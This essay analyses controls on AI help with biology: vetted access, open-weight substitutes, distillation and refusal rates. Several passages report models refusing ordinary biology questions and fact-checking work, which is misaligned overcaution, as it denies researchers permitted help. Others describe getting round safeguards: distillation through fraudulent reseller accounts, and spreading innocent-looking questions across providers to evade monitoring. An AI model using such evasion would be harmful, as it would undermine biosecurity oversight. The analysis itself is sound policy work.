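Feldman and colleagues propose introducing binding rules more gradually. US agencies that fund research could make grants conditional on vetting, and the federal government could itself vet individual researchers who use the riskiest tools. Feldman and colleagues cite the Federal Select Agent Program, which governs laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. Under that program, federal law bars certain people from access, the Justice Department assesses the rest, and each institution controls access day to day.

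The European regulator already has a basis for acting, because the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce biological risk. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, puts evaluating trusted access first among its five priorities. Evaluations have mostly covered the standard public version of a model, but vetted customers may get a quite different version.

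GovAI is right to put this first. If a vetting team approves the wrong applicant, that applicant keeps a more permissive model until someone notices, whereas an attacker gets only one answer when a classifier misses a request. OpenAI's June system card reports tests of what GPT-Rosalind-5.5 could do, but no test of whether an impostor could get through the application process. Such a test would be easy to describe to a regulator and fairly cheap to run.

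### Insiders, fronts and outsiders

Vetting works worst against a qualified scientist with a real job and project who intends harm. In the influenza example, the reviewer lets the work continue because it fits the vaccine researcher's declared purpose, but it would fit just as well if the researcher meant harm. Feldman and colleagues concede that no access control fully solves this problem. In the preprint, they added that "detecting slow, careful misuse remains challenging". The journal version omits this phrase and stresses the consequences for a user who gets caught.

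They reply that a named user with an employer has more to lose than an anonymous one, which should deter someone who hopes to keep a career but not someone who no longer cares about being caught. OpenAI's mainline terms require customers to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. The terms also refer to channels for reporting misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for insider threats. These precautions are sensible but depend on a colleague noticing something suspicious.

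An attacker can also invent the institution. Feldman and colleagues accept that a well-resourced state could set up a front, but answer that banks have learned to trace owners who hide behind layers of companies. They make their strongest claims for the scheme against lone actors. The record of DNA-synthesis companies, which have checked customers for years, is not encouraging. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* cites a test in which 36 of 38 providers filled a sensitive order from a fictitious organisation with no laboratory. Weak screening of the order may have been as much to blame as weak checks on the customer, and an AI host can keep monitoring users and withdraw access, whereas a DNA supplier cannot recall a parcel. Still, a website and a plausible email address are clearly not enough to establish that an institution is real.

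Better checks don't have to cost much. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* found that checking a DNA customer's legitimacy cost $1.18 when an AI model gathered the information and a person reviewed it, compared with $14.04 by hand. The study recommends leaving the final decision to people, partly because a language model could introduce its own biases.

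Checks can already be biased when people make the decisions. Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy tend to favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Their interviewees asked for flexible criteria, human judgement and free or cheap access. The framework helps somewhat, because a hosted tool at the low risk level needs no check and spares users the cost of running it themselves. But checks would be strictest for the most capable models.

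Feldman and colleagues suggest sponsorship for researchers without an institution. An established laboratory, or a third party charging a fee, could vouch for an independent scientist or a start-up. The sponsor's own access would suffer if the person misused the tool, so a cautious university has good reason to prefer people it already knows. Feldman and colleagues also treat a refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk, so a lack of connections would count against an honest applicant.

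Foreign researchers have had later or more limited access. GPT-Rosalind was open only to US customers for its first five months, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes an academic plan for laboratories at US universities but no equivalent for those elsewhere. Some of NTI's interviewees thought that scientists abroad would also find it hard to use a platform run by a US government body. One said that some researchers might withhold their names for fear that their interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

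## The case that API controls protect little or cost too much

Someone whom OpenAI and Anthropic both turn away can still download an open-weight model. SecureBio raises this objection even though it favours strong safeguards. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which gives results for 52 models, the best open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts, and closed models were only about four months ahead in capability. SecureBio concluded that even the strongest safeguards on closed models "offer little practical security" if capable and permissive open-weight models are freely available.

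### Open-weight substitutes

How much this matters depends partly on how long closed models stay ahead. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lead by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

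Kimi scored higher than Fable 5, which Anthropic would release to the public only with extra biological safeguards. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, less than five months after Fable 5's launch. The higher score doesn't show that Kimi matches Fable 5 in biology. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 on a related index with its fallbacks operating, so such scores may understate what Fable 5 can do without the fallbacks.

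Other estimates of the lag range from about four months to ten. The research organisation Epoch AI finds an average of four months since January 2026 on its own general index. The undated analysis *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, so public scores may make open-weight models look closer than they are. The lag may also vary by subject. On cybersecurity, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates four to seven months, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates six to seven.

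None of these figures is specific to biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes the closest measure, OpenAI's own test from August 2025. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk. That gap is very small, but it comes from one test of models that are now well out of date. SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index, which combines several biology tests using Epoch's method, could supply a current figure, but SecureBio did not give one when it launched the index.

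Defenders of API controls reply that the controls cover the most capable models and buy time. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) says that anyone making this argument should specify who is delayed, what else those people could use, and what protection others can put in place meanwhile. Four months is probably long enough to repair a classifier or warn DNA suppliers about a new risk, but not to pass a screening law. Developers cannot recall published weights, so the abilities that open-weight models have matched stay available to everyone, even after a new closed model restores the lead.

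### Copying through the API

A company with enough API access can also copy some of a closed model's abilities without seeing its weights, by training a weaker model on the closed model's outputs. This is called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three AI companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. It attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

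Moonshot makes Kimi, so copying may help explain why open-weight models are so close behind. Anthropic says its rivals' advances depend "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models, but it doesn't measure how much. It also uses the episode to argue for export controls, which it already supported.

The direct leak of biological knowledge was probably smaller. Anthropic reports that the campaigns concentrated on reasoning, coding and tool use. A classifier that blocks virology answers also keeps them out of a rival's training data. But better general reasoning is useful in biology too, and a copied model is unlikely to have the original's safeguards.

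The episode casts more doubt on account bans. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. The attacker in the earlier hypothetical example needed only about 42 accounts to get five answers past two independent layers of protection.

Anthropic has since tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters used most. This should help, but a reseller could pass an identity check under a real name and then sell the access. Liam Porr used someone else's account to produce his GPT-3 blog. A host therefore has to watch for signs that other people are using a verified account.

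### Questions that look harmless

Some defenders of open-weight models argue that a beginner in a laboratory mostly needs answers to ordinary questions, the kind a new student asks a senior colleague, and can ask them without mentioning anything dangerous. If the danger lies in these answers, a company hosting a closed model either supplies most of the help or has to refuse all questions about laboratory biology. This objection would hold even if every attacker used a closed model under a real name. These critics see little sense in restricting open-weight models for answering questions that closed models answer too.

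A host can look for patterns across requests, as Anthropic did in the copying case, but someone planning a biological attack would leave a much fainter pattern. In the copying case, hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which would have looked innocent on its own. An attacker's few dozen ordinary questions, spread over several months, could come from any biology student, and the attacker could divide them among several companies so that none saw the whole set.

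A host can also restrict a whole field, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. This defeats cover stories, but only when the field is clear from the question. Much laboratory technique is common to all of biology, so restricting it would block nearly all biologists.

A better answer is that the help people can most easily get with an innocent-looking request is often the easiest to find elsewhere. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by SecureBio's Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), ranks laboratory know-how by how hard it is to acquire. Beginners can learn routine techniques in days or weeks, often from published material, while diagnosing a failure that no manual covers takes years of experience. A model that explains routine techniques mostly repeats what textbooks and videos teach. A request to diagnose an unusual failure usually has to describe the experiment, which gives a classifier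 more information to assess. The critics are right that controls can't withhold most ordinary help, but that matters less if requests for the scarce help are harder to disguise.

### How much help there is to withhold

API controls can prevent only the harm that access to the model would add. If a model multiplies an attacker's chance of success by *R* compared with the best alternative, perfect controls would reduce that chance by a fraction 1 − 1/*R*, which is a third if *R* is 1.5 and nine-tenths if *R* is 10. Sceptics think *R* is small, and their best public evidence is a randomised laboratory trial.

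Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked alone, without protocols or teaching, and could try each task as often as they liked. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

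Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but no difference was statistically significant across all participants. The largest advantage was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even if they didn't finish.

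Hong and colleagues later pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. At the central estimate, perfect controls would reduce a novice's chance of success by about 30%. The reduction would be 62% at the top of the interval. At the bottom, AI would make success less likely, so controls would not reduce the novice's chances at all.

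The trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results still make a very large benefit unlikely for novices using those models.

Novices gained much more on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. (The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5.) In the laboratory, models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Success on written questions is therefore a poor predictor of success in the laboratory.

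Later models may help more. Participants used models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. By late 2026, SecureBio had found that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its classifiers off, scored about 61% on a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. Hong and colleagues point out that newer specialised tools make fewer of the sequence errors that held participants back, and that people will get better at using AI. They warn against treating their result as a worst case.

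The trial also leaves out experts. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, AI agents let experts test and refine far more designs than before. Anthropic worried mainly about well-resourced attackers using Fable 5, and says its assessments show that the model could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable anywhere else. This claim goes well beyond what the trial supports, and Fable 5 is much more capable than anything the trial tested.

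Jia and colleagues argue that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak defence, since many students and amateurs acquire the basic skills. The trial by Hong and colleagues partly supports them. More than half the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had not expected, but hardly anyone completed the core sequence. If people can learn basic skills without AI, a model adds little by teaching them. Its main contribution would be expert judgement, which is also what controls have the best chance of withholding.

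The trial compared AI with no AI, but an attacker blocked from a closed model can use an open-weight one. The relevant *R* for API controls is therefore the advantage of the best closed model over the best open-weight model, and a lead of a few months may be only a small advantage. Even a small reduction in the chance of a pandemic could be very valuable, but that argument for controls depends on how bad a pandemic would be, because nobody has shown that controls keep much from attackers.

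### What biologists lose

The near-total block on biology at Fable 5's launch affected people trying to understand symptoms, interpret laboratory results or learn biology for a course. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported that some sessions stopped mid-task. Anthropic said it had expected the restrictions to frustrate people, but that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

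On August 7, Anthropic announced a narrower classifier that cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. To develop it, staff consulted experts inside and outside the company and described harmless uses in much more detail. But virology, toxicology and molecular design were still restricted, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The announcement gave no rate of missed dangerous requests, only Anthropic's statement that it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. The 85% figure counts all biology fallbacks, so it does not measure how many of the requests now getting through the classifier should have stopped. Most were surely harmless, because most biology questions are, but even a large rise in missed dangerous requests would barely change the total.

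SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) provides the closest independent figures, which are for Claude Opus 5.5, a model with safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1. The table shows them alongside SecureBio's earlier results for GPT-6 Astra.

| Model with its safeguards | Prompts it should refuse: refused | Harmless and borderline prompts: answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% |
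| Claude Opus 5.5, October 29 | about 99% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, November 5 | about 99% | 56.7% |

Opus 5.5 missed about 1% of the prompts it should have refused, while GPT-6 Astra missed about 17%. But in November Opus 5.5 still failed to answer 43% of the harmless and borderline prompts, compared with about 5% for GPT-6 Astra. Anderljung and Hazell's targetedness measure begins by dividing the rate of correct catches by the rate of false alarms, which gives about 18 for GPT-6 Astra and 2 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic's choice makes sense only if answering a harmful request does far more damage than blocking a harmless or borderline one. The benchmark includes many harmless prompts close to the boundary, so it probably overstates how often people with everyday questions get blocked. SecureBio has not yet added tests of resistance to jailbreaks.

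Researchers in biology and biosecurity have had legitimate requests refused. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) describes using AI agents to check the facts in a review of biosecurity research. Nearly every model refused at some point, and Turner finished the checking by hand. For *Asking open models about molecular biology*, Constantinides and Quick (2026) asked several models a routine question about preparing clinical samples. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four open-weight models answered, and Quick, a subject expert, scored their answers between 60% and 85%, compared with 75% for Opus 5. The comparison cost $4.59, and the researchers used an online service to reach the open-weight models, so they didn't need hardware to run them. The test used one question and one grader, but it shows how easily a blocked user can switch to another model.

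The example also shows a tension between the objections. If an open-weight model answers just as well, a biologist and an attacker both lose little more than time when the closed model blocks them. The controls withhold more from both if the closed model is much better. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that the lost research can itself weaken biosecurity, because the same models speed up work on vaccines, diagnostics and pathogen detection. Vetted access is meant to exempt those researchers from the controls, but *BioTIER* (2026), the paper behind SecureBio's benchmark, finds little guidance on how to provide it.

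API controls can block more dangerous requests without blocking more harmless ones. When SecureBio retested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026, the share of dangerous prompts refused had risen from 46% to 74%, and the benchmark showed no drop in answers to harmless ones. Almost all the refusals now came from blocks at the API, whereas previously the model itself had declined. Google's system still let through about a quarter of the prompts SecureBio wanted refused.
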